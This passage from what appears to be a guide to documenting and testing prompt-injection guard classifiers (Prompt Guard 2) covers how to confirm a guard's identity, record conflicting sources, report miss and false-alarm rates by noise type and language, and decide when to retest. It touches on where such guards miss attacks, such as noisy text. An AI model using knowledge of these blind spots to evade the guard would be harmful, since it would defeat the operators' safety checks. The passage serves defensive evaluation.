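| Recheck | When the supplier announces a change, when labels on the saved texts change, or after six months |

The confidence entry should be based on the test result. If the labels match on all 90 texts, the deployed guard is unlikely to be unrelated to Prompt Guard 2, but a derivative that agreed with Prompt Guard 2 on 99% of texts would still match on all 90 about 40% of the time.

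The evidence entry should name each document, because official pages can conflict. *Prompt Guard 2 86M*, a page from Groq, which hosts the guard, describes it as a multimodal model with the architecture of Llama 4 Scout. The same page lists only text as input and links to Meta's card, which gives mDeBERTa as the base model. Groq's description would fit Llama Guard 4 much better. An assessor who recorded only "Llama 4, according to the host" would prepare tests for a BPE tokenizer, even though the guard's base model uses a Unigram tokenizer.

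Even two documents from the same developer can report different scores for the same model. Meta's card gives Prompt Guard 2 86M a score of 0.998 for ranking English attacks above benign prompts, while the paper by Chennabasappa and colleagues gives 0.98. A report that quotes either figure should include its source.

Identity and performance need separate entries, so that readers don't mistake a confident identification for a good test result. The performance entry should give the miss rate and false-alarm rate for clean text, for each type of noise and for each language, along with the threshold and the number of texts. If the product has two guards, the entry should also give the share of harmful texts that both miss.

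Even if the guard hasn't changed, operators should test its performance again when, for example, they launch the product in another language, connect an agent to a new data source, rewrite the guard's policy, or see a clear rise in noisy traffic. In the example with guards A and B, an operator who chose A when 10% of harmful texts were noisy should compare the guards again well before that share reaches 36%.
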